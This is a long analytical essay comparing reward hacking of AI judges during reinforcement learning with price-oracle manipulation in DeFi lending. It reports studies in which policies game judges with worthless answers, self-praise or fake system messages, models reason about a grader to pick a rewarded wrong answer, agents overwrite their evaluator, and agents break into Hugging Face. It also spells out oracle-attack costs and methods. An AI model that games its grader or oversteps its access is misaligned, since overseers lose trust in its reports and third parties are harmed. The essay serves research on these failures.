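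### Experiments with a known bias

A judge in ordinary use has many biases, and nobody can see the true reward, so it is hard to tell what a policy has exploited or when it began. Wang and colleagues therefore added a single bias. One judge scored each answer against the task's criteria, and this score stood in for the true reward. A second judge checked only whether the answer contained a chosen feature, and if it did, the policy's reward went up by 0.5. The score is an imperfect stand-in because the model behind the first judge has biases too, but the added bonus is known exactly.

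The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions, and tested four features on each: particular words, warm phrases, self-praise and a fixed three-part format. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and feature. The researchers counted exploitation as starting at the step where the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers.

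| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medicine | Warm phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |

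Without the bonus, training raised the policy's score on the instruction benchmark from 31.7 to 33.3, and on the medical one from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus, all three instruction runs ended with lower scores than the untrained model, as did the medical run with self-praise. The other two medical runs improved on the untrained model, but by much less than training without the bonus did.

The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means no association. Within each task, the policy exploited features with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature which tends to accompany good answers gets reinforced along with them, and so becomes common before the policy exploits the feature itself. Self-praise mostly accompanied poor answers, so training had to overcome that association first.

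Six runs is a small sample. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is, so a feature could be strongly associated with success but too rare for the policy to find by chance. Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity explains the lack of exploitation in the two settings where it didn't occur, warm phrases in the instruction task and the three-part format in medicine.

After onset, a feature spread faster if the policy could easily produce it. When prompted for each one, the untrained model produced the words, the warm phrases and the self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. The format also spread far more slowly in training, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3 or 1.0.

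### Exposure as a predictor

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether they could predict what a policy will exploit by multiplying how often it produces a type of answer by how often the judge accepts it. They used seven existing judges with naturally occurring flaws. The tasks were maths problems with whole-number answers, so a hidden checker could tell right from wrong. They studied 14 types of worthless answer, including lone punctuation marks, random characters, bare claims of correctness and text posing as a system message.

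Before each run, Lyu and colleagues measured the judge's false-positive rate by giving it an example of each type on 471 problems and counting how often it accepted. They also sampled the starting policy 4,000 times to measure the frequency of each type. Exposure is the false-positive rate multiplied by the frequency. They then multiply exposure by the 256 answers the policy writes in each training step to get the expected number of wrongly earned rewards per step.

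Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 samples belonged to any of the 14 types of worthless answer. So Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy to produce them, using 2,000 of its own correct answers with some replaced by worthless ones. Each type made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three versions of the policy. The same judge therefore graded each type at three different frequencies, so the researchers could separate the effect of frequency from that of the false-positive rate.

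The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Four judges graded hard and easy problems in 24 runs, three other judges graded hard problems in nine, and the remaining three runs were controls with nothing planted. Lyu and colleagues counted a type as exploited once wrongly accepted answers of that type had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive checks.

In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the type that the policy exploited first had the highest exposure, the product of false-positive rate and frequency. That type had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and the highest frequency in only two. In five runs it had neither. Exposure had a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting which types the policy would exploit at all. In the 24 runs with the original four judges, an exploited type had a higher exposure than an unexploited one in 97.4% of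 comparisons, against 93.7% for the false-positive rate alone.

If a type makes up 1% of answers and the judge accepts it 75% of the time, it earns 256 × 0.01 × 0.75 = 1.92 rewards per step. That was the lowest exposure at which exploitation occurred in the main runs. Among the runs on hard problems, 12 of the 13 whose leading type reached this level ended in exploitation, and none of the eight below it did.

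These results don't establish an exposure of 1.92 as a safe limit. The types that took over had collected between 234 and 804 rewards beforehand, which suggests that a type takes off after a roughly fixed number of rewards and that a lower exposure mainly means a longer wait. Lyu and colleagues fitted a line that predicts the onset at about 280 steps divided by the exposure, or around step 144 for an exposure of 1.92. By the same formula, a type with an exposure of 0.5 would take off after more than 500 steps, but these runs stopped at 300.

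Lyu and colleagues tested the two factors against each other in six more runs. In each run, they planted only two types, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one run for each pair.

| Planted type | Share of answers | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
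| Claim of a proof, without the proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Lone symbol | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| Opening phrase with no reasoning | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| Claim of a proof, without the proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
| Text posing as a system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

The false-positive rate alone predicts the wrong type in the first two pairs, as does frequency alone in the last pair. Exposure correctly predicted the type in all six runs. The onset also fell within the predicted window each time, though always in the first half.

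### Why a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small general model to check mathematical answers, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against each version of the judge. The fine-tuned judge's rewards tracked those of GPT-4o, the reference judge, for about 450 steps, then rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. Training against the original model, which was less accurate, did not lead to exploitation.

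Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same starting policies for both judges. The fine-tuned judge was again more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%. But it accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original judge. For an opening phrase with no reasoning, the rates were 61% and 37%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one. That was the only run where the original judge's highest exposure passed 1.92.

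An accuracy test uses the kinds of answers that models usually give, which are hardly ever lone symbols, so a judge can do well on it and still have a serious flaw that the test doesn't cover. Huang and colleagues found that the original judge also accepted many kinds of empty answer, and suspected that their policy was not strong enough to exploit them.

Judges can be both accurate and robust. Another judge in both studies gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. Its smaller version was the most accurate of the four main judges in Lyu's experiments. It accepted each of the 14 types on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

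### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues gave the untrained policy eight attempts at each problem, then classed problems it solved once or twice as hard and those it solved five to seven times as easy. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems with planted answers and in none of the 12 on easy problems, even though some types had exposures as high as 9.4 on the easy problems. Early in training, the judges accepted the same share of worthless answers, 14.7%, in both sets.

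The difference arises because training compares answers within each group, so a type of bad answer becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. At the start, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all answers to hard problems and about 65% of those to easy ones. A type of bad answer that they accept half the time is therefore well above average on hard problems but below average on easy ones, where training makes it rarer.

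An accepted bad answer also has more influence on training when the problem is hard, because the judge accepts fewer of the other answers in its group. If it is the only accepted answer in a group of eight, its advantage is about 2.5, as in the earlier example. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of about 0.54. Averaged over the early steps, the advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems.

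The hard and easy sets came partly from different sources, so they differed in more than difficulty. The arithmetic would still apply to any training method that compares answers within a group. This is worrying because developers mostly want to train on problems their model cannot yet solve.

### What happened when one type was blocked

Lyu and colleagues tested the obvious fix, a rule that rejects a known bad answer. They repeated four of the runs on hard problems with one type of bad answer blocked, and again recorded their predictions first. Policies still exploited the judge in all four runs.

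In two runs, they blocked the type with the highest false-positive rate, as an audit of the judge alone would have recommended. This did not change which type the policy exploited first. In the other two, they blocked the type the policy had exploited in the original run, and the policy turned to a different one. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

Exposure predicted the new winner in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the run where exposure failed, the judge accepted 30% of answers of the predicted type, barely more than its 26% acceptance rate for all the policy's answers. Because the two rates were so close, the type gained almost nothing from each acceptance. A refined score that subtracts the average acceptance rate ranked the actual winner second instead of third.

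Starting exposure also predicts little about what happens after the first takeover. Once one type fills most of the groups, the average acceptance rate rises to that type's own rate, and only something the judge accepts even more often can still gain. In three of the six runs with two planted types, the other type later overtook the early winner, even though its exposure had started at only 0.89 to 1.46. Anyone using exposure to decide what to fix would have to measure it again during training.

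### Errors that nobody planted

The main weakness of Lyu's evidence is that it relies on planted answers. These made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than a policy would produce by itself, and the controls showed no exploitation. The runs with two planted types are more realistic in this respect, but there were only six. All the experiments used a single policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 12 main runs that showed exploitation started from only three versions of it.

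Huang's 7-billion-parameter policy found symbols and gibberish without help, so this kind of failure doesn't require planting. But most bad answers that a judge accepts are not gibberish. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions and looked at each criterion that the training judge had newly marked as met since the last check. They counted a mark as wrong if three leading models all disagreed with it. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the share of wrong marks rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The share rose similarly in medicine for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward.

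The judge kept making the same few kinds of marking error. It gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated something as stated when the answer had at most implied it, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The mix of errors hardly changed during training. The policies were mostly doing more of what the judge had always wrongly accepted, rather than discovering new tricks, which is roughly what the exposure account predicts.

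It is unknown whether exposure could predict these subtler failures. Lyu's detectors recognise only answers with no real mathematics in them, and it is much harder to count how often a policy half-meets a criterion. The judge's error rate can also shift as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge working without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. An audit before training would have put its false-positive rate at 32%, but by the end of training the rate might be 83%.

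## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it fail?

Manipulating an oracle and gaming a judge cause the same basic failure, in which an automatic system acts on a reported value that no longer matches the true one. The two cases differ in what causes the mismatch and what might correct it.

| | Price oracle | AI judge used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who optimises | A trader who picks a target | A training algorithm that reinforces whatever scores well |
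| What an attempt costs | The loss on trades that move the price, or little more than fees within one transaction | One more sampled answer, at the developer's expense |
| What is gained | Borrowed assets or withdrawn profits | A higher probability of repeating the behaviour |
| What the truth is | What the collateral would sell for after the manipulation | The quality that the designers want |
| What corrects a false value | Other traders, who profit by selling at the inflated price | Nothing automatic |
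| Who notices | Anyone who reads the public ledger | The developers, if they compare the scores with something better |
| What can be undone | Seldom a completed transfer, sometimes an open position | The model's weights, but not answers already given or data already reused |

### What a policy has instead of capital

*SecPLF* (2024) defines an attacker's profit as the loan minus the cost of the attack. *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (2026) defines the cost of moving the price as the smallest loss an attacker must take to shift the oracle's output by a given factor, before other traders correct the price. For a single pool, a lending protocol can calculate this cost before it accepts a token as collateral.

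A policy has no money to lose. It is limited by how many answers it can try and how many training steps follow from them. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a run allowed a total of 76,800 answers and took about five hours on one graphics card. The developers pay for these attempts as part of ordinary training.

Exposure measures how fast a type of bad answer turns attempts into rewards. It leaves out what the policy gives up, since each bad answer takes the place of another answer that the judge might also have accepted. Lyu and colleagues include this in a second score:

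expected advantage = frequency × (false-positive rate − *q*) ÷ √(*q* × (1 − *q*))

Here *q* is the share of all the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. Suppose a type makes up 1% of answers and the judge accepts it half the time. On hard problems, with *q* at 20%, the score is 0.01 × 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.0075, and training makes the type more common. On easy problems, with *q* at 65%, the score is about −0.003, and the type becomes rarer. The closest equivalent to a profit condition for a policy is that the judge must accept the bad answer more often than it accepts the alternatives. In the 24 runs with the original four judges, an exploited type had a higher score than an unexploited one in 99.3% of comparisons, and higher exposure in 97.4%. A flaw that Gupta and Joshi cite is also consistent with this condition. It worked only half the time, and the policy never exploited it because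 the advantage was too low.

The two conditions differ once an attack is under way. A trader must pay more to distort a pool's price further, and multiplying the price by nine takes almost five times the payment needed to double it. A policy that has found a bad answer that the judge accepts can repeat it using no more resources than any other answer requires. Each reward also makes the policy more likely to repeat that answer. The types that took over in Lyu's main runs collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times the rate that their starting exposure implied.

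An auditor can estimate both quantities in advance. Lyu and colleagues measured how often the policy produced each type using only about 5% as many answers as one run generates. But the cost of manipulating a pool is the same for any trader, whereas exposure depends on both the policy and the judge, so a judge that was safe for last year's model may not be safe for this year's.

### Nothing pulls an inflated score back down

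Other traders profit by selling an overpriced token, which pushes its price back down, so a manipulator has to finish before that happens or keep paying to hold the price up. *SoK* describes an attack on the lending protocol Inverse Finance in which the attacker inflated the price of the protocol's token on the exchange Sushiswap and borrowed against it one block later, before automated traders could bring the price back down.

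Nobody makes money by lowering a judge's inflated score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tracks verifier acceptance and actual correctness separately in three settings where the policy gave some bad answers from the start. In one, acceptance rose while correctness fell throughout the recorded period. In another, correctness fell later. In the third, where bad answers made up a smaller share at the start, both rose throughout. A few accepted bad answers therefore need not ruin a run, but once correctness had begun to fall while acceptance rose, further training did not close the gap.

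Wang and colleagues saw the same thing in their runs with a planted bias. In all but one of the runs where exploitation occurred, the rewarded feature became at least 40% more common in the 100 steps after onset. Growth stops once the judge accepts nearly everything, but by then the feature already dominates the model's outputs.

Developers can pull a policy back toward its starting point by penalising it for moving away, though Lyu's runs had no such penalty. The penalty is a poor substitute for arbitrage because it resists real improvements along with false ones. A trader who sells an overpriced token has to judge what the token is worth, but the penalty measures only how far the policy has moved, regardless of whether its answers are good.

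### What the reported value should match

Eisenberg's buying really did raise MNGO's market price, but Mango's lenders needed to know what the tokens would sell for once he stopped. The market price is normally a fair estimate of that, but his manipulation made it a bad one.

During an attack, a better estimate of the price is often still available elsewhere. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020) reconstructs an attack on the lending platform bZx, which took its price for sUSD, a token meant to be worth a dollar, from two exchanges. The attacker traded on both to lower the price of one ETH from 268 sUSD to 108, which made sUSD look about two and a half times as valuable. Other platforms still showed 268. The attacker then borrowed ETH against the overvalued sUSD and made about $635,000 in a single transaction.

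Persuading a judge to accept a wrong sum, by contrast, does not make the sum right. A more accurate judge would therefore solve the problem, at least in principle, provided its accuracy held on the answers that training produces, whereas a more accurate oracle would not have helped Mango.

However, a policy can also do well on the benchmarks people use to check its true quality. Wang's team tested its models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a language model compares pairs of answers. The model that had learned to praise itself on the instruction task had the lowest score on the instruction benchmark, but it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3 and well above the 8.5 of the model trained without the bonus. A developer who checked only Arena-Hard would therefore have picked the worse model. Wang's team suspects that some of the habits a model learns from one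 judge also earn higher scores from the Arena-Hard judge.

Some errors matter less in an AI judge than in a price oracle. A lender needs the ratio between two prices to be about right, while a training algorithm that compares answers within a group mainly needs their order. If a judge gives every answer 0.2 points too many, the group's average also rises by 0.2, so each answer's advantage (its score relative to that average) stays the same. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests this on tasks where an exact program could score every answer. Its 4-billion-parameter policies trained against several degraded verifiers, modelled on shortcuts that practitioners take. The verifiers whose errors preserved the ranking of answers did no harm, including a language model acting as judge. The harmful ones erred towards accepting answers. One of them, which tested a substitute for the full rule,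 lowered the true reward in every repetition, though not always by a statistically significant amount.

An inflated score is a weaker warning sign than an inflated price. A token reported at twice its value is dangerous collateral even if it still ranks below bitcoin. A judge that gives every answer too high a score may be harmless, and to find out, developers have to check which answers it favours.

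### Who notices, and what they can undo

Manipulation on a blockchain happens in public. Anyone can run a node on Hyperliquid's network and record every order, trade and position. *Public Trader Identity* (2026) did this to rebuild the order books of Hyperliquid's ten busiest markets. Blockworks' *A perp too far* reports that outsiders watched the vault's losses mount during the JELLY episode before the validators acted. Victims also have a strong reason to investigate, because they have lost money.

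Training logs are usually private, and developers hope to see scores rise. Wang and colleagues write that reward hacking often becomes visible only after training has gone wrong. Sometimes it takes much longer to notice. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures, which the company first saw clearly in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had run into a few goblins asked colleagues to count them. They found that mentions of goblins in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

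OpenAI found the cause of ChatGPT's goblin mentions only after GPT-5.4. No test score had dropped, and a single mention was harmless. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored answers that mentioned creatures higher than other answers to the same problem. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two thirds of the goblin mentions, but the habit had also spread to responses without that personality.

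Undoing the damage ought to be easier in training. On Hyperliquid, a block's trades and positions are final once the network commits it, and validators had to vote to spare the vault. Developers can, on their own, go back to a saved copy of a model, called a checkpoint, and continue training from there.

Developers need to know which checkpoint to choose. In one experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, a policy trained against a weak judge peaked at step 200, as scored by a stronger panel, while a policy trained against a strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint. Going back to step 200 would have recovered the best version of the first policy. But the developers could not have identified that step from the weak judge's scores, so they would have needed to run the panel, or something like it, throughout training.

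Restoring a checkpoint also resets only the model's weights, not the training data. By the time OpenAI found the source of the goblins, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and its fine-tuning data contained many answers with creatures in them. The company removed the reward and filtered its data, but it had to rely on an instruction against goblins for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool. *Countdown-Code* suggests that a small amount of contaminated data can be enough to pass on a hack. Its models could either solve a puzzle or tamper with the puzzle's test, and they learned reward hacking from fine-tuning data in which as little as 1% of the examples were hacks. Developers who train a new model on an earlier one's answers may therefore pass on a hack even after rolling the earlier model back.

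### How much intent a policy has

The bZx attacker had to choose a platform, the order of trades and their sizes before sending the transaction. The 2020 reconstruction shows that much better choices would have yielded about $1.1 million, and a trader who misses them forgoes the extra profit. Training, by contrast, can start from an accident and improve on it over thousands of answers, so goblins could appear without anyone at OpenAI, or the model itself, intending them.

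This contrast is weaker for the most capable models. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that recent models often reason about how they are evaluated and then take several steps to get a high score, whereas earlier systems found hacks by accident. However, written reasoning is uncertain evidence, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down.

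Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured the effect without relying on what a model writes. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and another authority, such as the developer, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader prefers, the model is responding to its beliefs about the grader and not just to the mention of a style.

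The researchers applied this to successive checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. They also give an example from a late checkpoint of a model under evaluation. A user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of text implied that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about this and answered 4.

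Højmark and colleagues separate this tendency from reward hacking, since a model can learn to skip difficult tests without thinking about rewards, or may think about them constantly and still behave well. Still, a model that acts on beliefs about its grader somewhat resembles a trader who studies an oracle. Such a model could also make the exposure calculation wrong, because the calculation assumes that bad answers start out rare and become more common through reinforcement. A model that works out what the grader accepts might give a bad answer often from the start.

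### Misspecification or an adversary?

The August 2026 essay that objects to the word "hacking" and takes the legal system as its model treats the whole problem as misspecification, meaning that the search for a high reward succeeded but the reward was wrong. It argues that closing loopholes one at a time will not fix this for long, because models that take on longer tasks have more ways to reach an unintended reward, and more training makes the search more thorough.

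One response is to keep training the judge so that it improves alongside the policy. The essay favours this but predicts that it will eventually fall short. The policy learns from the judge's verdicts, and it can have as many of those as its developers will pay for. The judge learns what people want from examples that people have labelled. It cannot use its own verdicts to settle new borderline cases, because those verdicts are what is in doubt. The policy can therefore keep learning about the judge after the judge has learned all it can from the labelled examples. The result by Aouad and colleagues is consistent with this, since the amount of useful optimisation in their formula grows only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons.

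The essay concedes that current failures are often much simpler. Its main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By its account, the agents' task was impossible because files they needed were missing, and the grader could not detect this. Almost any language model, if asked, would have said that breaking into another company was wrong, but the training system did not use that information.

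An experiment with correct rewards casts doubt on the claim that the fault lies in the reward. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner asked GPT-4o mini to solve coding problems with instructions that encouraged hacking. They kept only the honest solutions and trained models on them with the instructions removed. Hacking could still increase, even though every final answer in the training data was one the designers wanted.

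In the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, however, the team reports that 32% of the reasoning traces that came with those answers stated an intention to pass the tests. Turner's explanation is that training reinforces the thinking that led to an answer as well as the answer. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had hacked at high rates to begin with. The dataset had only 146 examples, and the models were trained to imitate chosen answers, without a reward. A defender of the misspecification view could reply that labels which ignore the reasoning are incomplete. That reply is fair, but it lets "the reward was wrong" describe almost any bad result of training.

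Evidence is mixed for the rival view, that designers should treat the policy as an adversary and assume it will find any flaw. Without planted examples, Lyu's small policy produced only five worthless answers of the known types in 76,800 attempts, against a judge that would have accepted many of them, and it exploited nothing. But when Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the previously exploited type blocked from the start, the policy exploited a different type. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that could overwrite their own evaluator. Early attempts failed and became rarer, but hacking later returned and succeeded, most readily where honest rewards were scarce. By the end of one such run, 99.9% of the outputs were hacks.

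A designer can use both views. Misspecification better explains where a small policy's hacks come from, and it directs attention to impossible tasks and careless graders, which are easy to fix. After a fix, it is safer to assume the policy will act as an adversary, and that assumption becomes more accurate as models get better at working out how they are graded. The essay denies that the policy is an opponent, but its recommendation of a judge that searches for the policy's weaknesses treats it as one.

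### "Rules as written"

The misspecification argument sounds like the defence that whatever the code permits is allowed, which Eisenberg came close to making about his own trades. Both start from the fact that the system followed its own rules. In finance, the person who took the money uses this fact to justify keeping it, whereas in training, critics use it against the developers, who wrote the rules and can change them. Nobody argues that the policy is entitled to its reward.

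The defence also has a limit in finance that matters for AI agents. In WilmerHale's account of the ruling, Mango's rules did not settle whether Eisenberg's purchases on other exchanges were lawful. Similarly, a badly designed test may explain why agents broke into Hugging Face, but the test's rules could not authorise the break-in because Hugging Face had no part in the test.

Courts can hold a trader to a rule that no software enforces, and the prospect of a trial may deter the next trader. Training has no direct equivalent. The model that answered 4 already had the rule, because the user had asked for an odd number, but it had learned to give more weight to what it predicted the grader would reward.

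## Does combining several sources or judges help?

A lending protocol that uses several prices is harmed less by a false one, just as a panel of AI judges can outvote a member that has been fooled. Oracle designers mainly combine readings by averaging one market's price over time or by taking the median price across several markets. Both methods assume that someone who distorts one reading cannot distort the others just as easily. That assumption is often reasonable for prices, but much less so for AI judges.

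### Averaging over time

To support a time-weighted average, a trading pool keeps a running total of its price, adding the current price for every second that passes. A contract reads the total at two moments and applies the formula given in *ACon$^2$* (2022):

average price = (later total − earlier total) ÷ time elapsed

Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, so a 30-minute window covers 150 blocks. If an attacker quadruples the price for one block, the 30-minute average is (149 × 1 + 1 × 4) ÷ 150 = 1.02 times the true price. That 2% rise is far below the 25% an attacker needs when the liquidation threshold is 80%.

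The defence relies on other traders to correct the price. *Improved Price Oracles* (Angeris and Chitra, 2020) proves for a broad class of pools that a trader who exploits price differences earns the most by bringing the pool's price into line with the outside market. But the proof assumes an outside market so large that the trader's own orders don't move it. A token like MAMO, which traded mostly in two pools, has no such market, so the pull back to a fair price is weaker.

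Averaging also causes delay. In the earlier example of a $100 loan against 10 tokens, if the market price drops suddenly from $15 to $11 and stays there, the 30-minute average takes almost 19 minutes to reach $12.50, where liquidation begins. For the first nine minutes, the average is more than 25% above the market price, so anyone can buy tokens at $11, borrow more than $11 against each one and default. The delay creates the same opportunity as a manipulated price, at no cost to the borrower. Shortening the window reduces the delay but makes manipulation easier. *ACon$^2$* attributes the loss at Inverse Finance mainly to a short window.

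### What a sustained distortion costs

In the earlier pool of 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, quadrupling the price costs the attacker up to $1 million each time other traders undo it. Doing so in all 150 blocks would cost up to $150 million. The usual argument for long windows is that the cost of an attack grows in proportion to their length.

Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer (2022), in *TWAP Oracle Attacks*, dispute this argument. They describe an attack on simple averages that distorts the price in a single block and costs less than the sustained attack. In the pool example, raising the price to 451 times its normal level for one block also raises the 150-block average to four times normal, since (149 + 451) ÷ 150 = 4. This would cost about $39 million, roughly a quarter of the cost of the sustained attack. One extreme block costs less than many moderate ones because the attacker's loss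 grows roughly with the square root of the price multiple, while the effect on the average grows with the multiple itself.

A geometric mean, which multiplies the prices together and takes a root, gives less weight to extremes. The security firm ChainSecurity notes that the third version of Uniswap, a widely used exchange built from such pools, uses a geometric mean where the second version used a simple average. Quadrupling the price in one of 150 blocks raises a geometric mean by only 0.9%. Raising it by 25% through a single block would require paying about $37 trillion into the example pool. With two distorted blocks, each payment falls to about $8.6 billion. ChainSecurity also notes that the capital needed shrinks dramatically as the attacker controls more blocks in the window.

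This became more of a concern when Ethereum switched to proof of stake in 2022. The network now picks each block's producer at random, in proportion to their deposits, and announces the choices a few minutes ahead. A producer due to make two blocks in a row can distort the price at the end of the first and reverse the trade at the start of the second, before anyone else can trade against it. The attack then costs little more than fees, although the attacker still needs the capital. One remaining risk, according to ChainSecurity, is that the network may discard the second block, leaving the distorted price for other traders to exploit.

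An operator with 20% of all deposits would produce both blocks in 4% of consecutive pairs, or nearly 300 pairs a day, and all three blocks in 0.8% of runs of three. Uniswap concluded in its own study that attacks over three or more blocks were more feasible, but likely only for operators with a large share. It also thought too little money depended on its price averages at the time to make an attack worthwhile. But the forum post *TWAP oracle extension to mitigate the risk of oracle manipulation under PoS* reports that the lending protocol Euler moved several markets from time-weighted averages to Chainlink.

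Uniswap preferred to fix this by having more money in the pool at extreme prices. Depositors in its newer pools choose the price range at which their money can be traded, and beyond those ranges the price can move almost freely. Uniswap estimated that adding $1 million across a wide range in one large pool would raise the cost of a two-block attack by about $360 billion. It also suggested replacing the average price over time with the median, which an attacker could control only by distorting more than half of the blocks.

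The designers of a protocol need to know whether an attacker would spend more on keeping a price false for a given time than they would earn from it. *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* states this as a condition, but leaves tight lower bounds on the cost over several blocks to future work. A long window provides some protection, but without those bounds we can't assume that doubling its length doubles the cost of an attack.

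### Medians and independent sources

Suppose seven services report a token's price. Four honest ones give $14.90, $15.00, $15.05 and $15.10, and three dishonest ones give $60. The median is the fourth value in order, $15.10, while the mean is $34.29. If the dishonest services reported zero instead, the median would be $14.90. They can affect which honest value becomes the median, but they cannot push it outside the honest range. If four of the seven were dishonest, they could set the median to any price.

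This guarantee depends on the services using different sources. If all seven read the price from one exchange, a manipulator only has to move the price there, and seven honest services will report the same false price. Eisenberg bought MNGO on three platforms, so taking the median of their prices would not have stopped him.

When the sources are trading pools, the cost of moving the price in each pool matters as much as the number of pools. The table uses seven separate pools, each the size of the example pool, and assumes that other traders take the full profit from the distorted prices.

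| Target: reported price multiplied by | Loss if the oracle uses the mean and the attacker pushes one pool | Loss if it uses the median and the attacker pushes four |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $5.8 million | $4.0 million |
| 9 | $11.4 million | $10.7 million |
| 25 | $22.2 million | $25.6 million |

The mean is harder to manipulate than the median when the distortion is small, because it draws on every pool, but the median is safer against large distortions. *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* explains that once a pool's price has tripled, each further increase costs less than the one before, so an attacker spends less by concentrating on one pool.

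An attacker who wants to move a median will target the pools that hold the least money. If four of the seven pools were nearly empty, controlling the median would cost the attacker almost nothing. The same study proves that weighting each pool by the amount of money it holds maximises the minimum loss an attacker must take to move the median, whatever the size of the distortion.

If traders instantly equalise prices across the pools, an attacker has to move all seven together, which costs $7 million to quadruple the price under either rule. Links between markets therefore make manipulation more expensive. Similarity between AI judges makes manipulation easier, because an answer that fools one judge may fool the others with no extra effort.

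### Nostra, September 2026

Nostra, a lending protocol on the Starknet blockchain, lost about $3.5 million in September 2026 when its oracle combined a good price with a bad one. The collateral was Nostra's own token, NSTR, and all the NSTR in circulation was worth only about $550,000. Nostra confirmed that a manipulated NSTR price had caused the loss, but had not published its promised post-mortem by 23 September. Most details come from outside security researchers, whose findings the news site Rekt collects in *Nostra* (2026).

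By these accounts, the attacker created a new pool for NSTR with little money in it. A market data service appears to have started using that pool as a reference, and a small purchase then moved its quoted price from a fraction of a cent to just over $99. Nostra's oracle, Pragma, blended this quote with a sound one it had received from another source less than eleven minutes earlier.

One researcher calculated that the resulting price was about 8,306 times the real one and that the collateral behind the loan was worth about $421, which would be $3.5 million at the resulting price. These figures are consistent with a price set at the midpoint between $99 and a fraction of a cent. That midpoint is about $49.50, and dividing it by 8,306 gives a real price of 0.6 cents.

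A median offers no protection with two sources, because the median of two numbers is usually their midpoint, which is also their mean. Pragma offers medians among other ways of combining prices, according to the security firm Asymmetric Research. To multiply the midpoint by *r*, according to *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, an attacker can leave one source alone and multiply the other by 2*r* − 1. Always taking the lower quote would have saved Nostra, but it would also have let an attacker with one false low quote liquidate sound loans.

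The gap between the quotes was the clearest warning available. When two sources differ by a factor of thousands, at least one is wrong, but there is no way to tell which from the quotes alone, so the safe response is to supply no price. With a third independent source, taking the median would have discarded the bad quote.

Pragma says it had warned Nostra that the NSTR feed was high-risk. In March 2025, Nostra had already paused borrowing against two other tokens after its oracle overstated their value about threefold, and had admitted that it had no fallback source. Fallback sources are often hard to find for small tokens. *ACon$^2$* notes that the operators who supply Chainlink's prices have little interest in minor coins, so the tokens whose prices are cheapest to move also tend to have the fewest independent sources.

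### Three judges instead of one

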